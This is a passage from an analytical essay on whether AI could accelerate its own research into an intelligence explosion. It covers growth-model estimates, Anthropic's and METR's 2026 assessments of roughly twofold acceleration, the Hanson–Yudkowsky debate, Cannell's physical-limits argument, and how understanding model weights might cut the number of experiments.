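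Nobody has measured the increase per point directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from the survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. They assumed that AI had given engineers little or no help in early 2025, when the best Claude model scored about 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by about 1.9 rather than 3, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

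They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. The first part of the calculation is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. In a note for METR, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

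An acceleration could also begin and then run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI can at most double its speed, however good AI becomes at writing kernels. And if AI speeds up only some parts of training, the other parts end up taking most of the time, as the experiments did in the ten-day round. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches.

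Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If many discoveries help only at larger scale, a company with a fixed number of chips would gain less and less from them. But better models also bring in money for more chips. This second feedback loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

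### What has happened at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly assesses whether AI is dramatically accelerating its own progress. In July 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross the threshold for such an acceleration. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, its estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

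METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave a higher figure. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

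On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

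Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure.

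Anthropic's and METR's assessments differ less than they appear to. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.8 from 2.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

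Employees report much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If people did their own work 12 times as fast and overall progress only doubled, then by the arithmetic of the ten-day round, about 45% of the research process hadn't sped up at all. Even infinitely fast thinking would then raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2 times.

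METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this, because its view had changed several times as more information came in. The mismatch more likely comes from the polls. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and most of the past year's progress came before the newest model existed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers add each day to calculate that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output. This assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

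The polls would matter a great deal if they were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a model that doubles research effort is above the threshold if its score is less than about 4.5 points higher than its predecessor's. But a person who works twice as fast doesn't double research effort, because research also needs computing power.

If METR is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because people have used AI to write code and run experiments. No published evidence links the gain to analysing the models' weights. The gain therefore counts against step 4 if "slow" means no faster than human researchers working alone. It doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and hardware were growing too. The finding also covers only tasks whose results are easy to score. Epoch AI gives the same caveat for an earlier industry-wide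 acceleration, which seems to have begun in 2024 with the first reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering). If that timing is right, a new training method found by people can also speed up progress.

### Many pieces or a few insights

In the growth model, d is an input, with no explanation of why it should be high or low. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued about that question, in 2008, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for.

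Hanson thought that what people call intelligence is mostly a very large stock of content, such as facts, skills and methods, each of which helps with a limited range of tasks. Minds acquire these pieces separately, so no single discovery improves more than a small part of the whole. He therefore expected AI to advance much as an economy does, through countless contributions from many organisations that trade with and copy each other. He thought well of Cyc because its staff took content seriously and had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

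Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into a mind's architecture matter far more, because a better architecture improves everything the mind learns afterwards. His main evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had needed many times as much searching as the last, evolution should have slowed down sharply on the way to modern humans. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In the growth model's terms, he was arguing that d had been modest even for a process with no understanding.

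The weak point of this evidence is the assumption that everything humans achieve comes from the brain. Much of human ability comes from culture, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones discovered. A small change that made people better at learning from each other could have had enormous effects without making any individual brain much better at solving new problems. That would fit Hanson's view, since human ability would then consist mostly of accumulated content.

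Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go without human games. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple architecture had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge within days. Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that one more such tool is little evidence of how many a general mind needs.

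Language models partly support each of them. One short training procedure can give a model content for an enormous range of tasks, and nobody has to enter it by hand as Cyc's staff did. But the models need vast amounts of text, and Li found that newer models store no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size.

The programmer Jacob Cannell gave a different reason to doubt an explosion in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He agreed that a fairly simple learning procedure can produce a mind, but thought there was little to gain from improving it. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. Cannell argued that fast, reliable computing and sending signals over a distance both take much more than this, and that the brain is close to the best that physics permits given these demands. If so, an AI couldn't become thousands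 of times more efficient than a brain just by rewriting its software.

Other writers have disputed his physics, but even if he was right, a brain could carry out each operation with as little energy as possible and still perform far more operations than a better algorithm would need. An AI can also use thousands of times more power than the brain's 20 watts or so. Today's networks still need far more data than people do.

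All three views depend on where a mind's complexity lies. Hanson thinks most of it is in content that has no compact description, so Step 2 is true of the part that matters, and improvement is slow because there is so much to acquire. Yudkowsky thinks the part that matters most is an architecture short enough to understand, so a mind may contain any amount of incompressible content and still improve quickly. Cannell thinks nearly all the complexity is in what the mind learns, but that the obstacle to fast improvement is the computation learning takes, so a system that understood its own weights perfectly would still face the same physical limits.

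### Fewer experiments for each gain

Understanding could speed up the loop by making some experiments unnecessary. Suppose researchers could predict the results of half their experiments well enough to skip them. In the ten-day round, the experiments for each gain would take one and a half days instead of three, and the limit on the speed-up would double to 6.7.

A single saving of this kind shortens every doubling but doesn't move a system across the threshold. If it halves all the work in the run with d = 2.5, the doublings take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months instead of 12, 15 and 18.8, and each one still takes 25% longer than the last. To keep progress from slowing, the analysis itself has to keep improving. If every doubling also brought better predictions that removed 20% of the remaining work, d would fall from 2.5 to 2 and the doublings would stop getting longer. With any larger saving, progress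 would accelerate.

Some of this understanding need not involve the weights. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. If this number stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating would weaken the bottleneck. Scaling laws already allow some extrapolation, but other results, such as the Claude agents' supervision method, don't transfer cleanly to large models. A theory that predicted such failures could save many expensive runs. Because it would be a theory of training procedures, researchers might find one even if step 2 is true.

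By reading the weights, researchers could also tell sooner whether a training run is succeeding. Anyone who judged the modular addition network only by its results might have stopped training before it began to solve new problems. Nanda and colleagues could detect its earlier progress, but only because they had already worked out the algorithm from the finished network. To judge a language model's training this way, researchers would need to know in advance what a better algorithm for the task looks like inside the model. Existing explanations cover only a small part of what language models do, so for most abilities researchers still have to finish the run and test the result.
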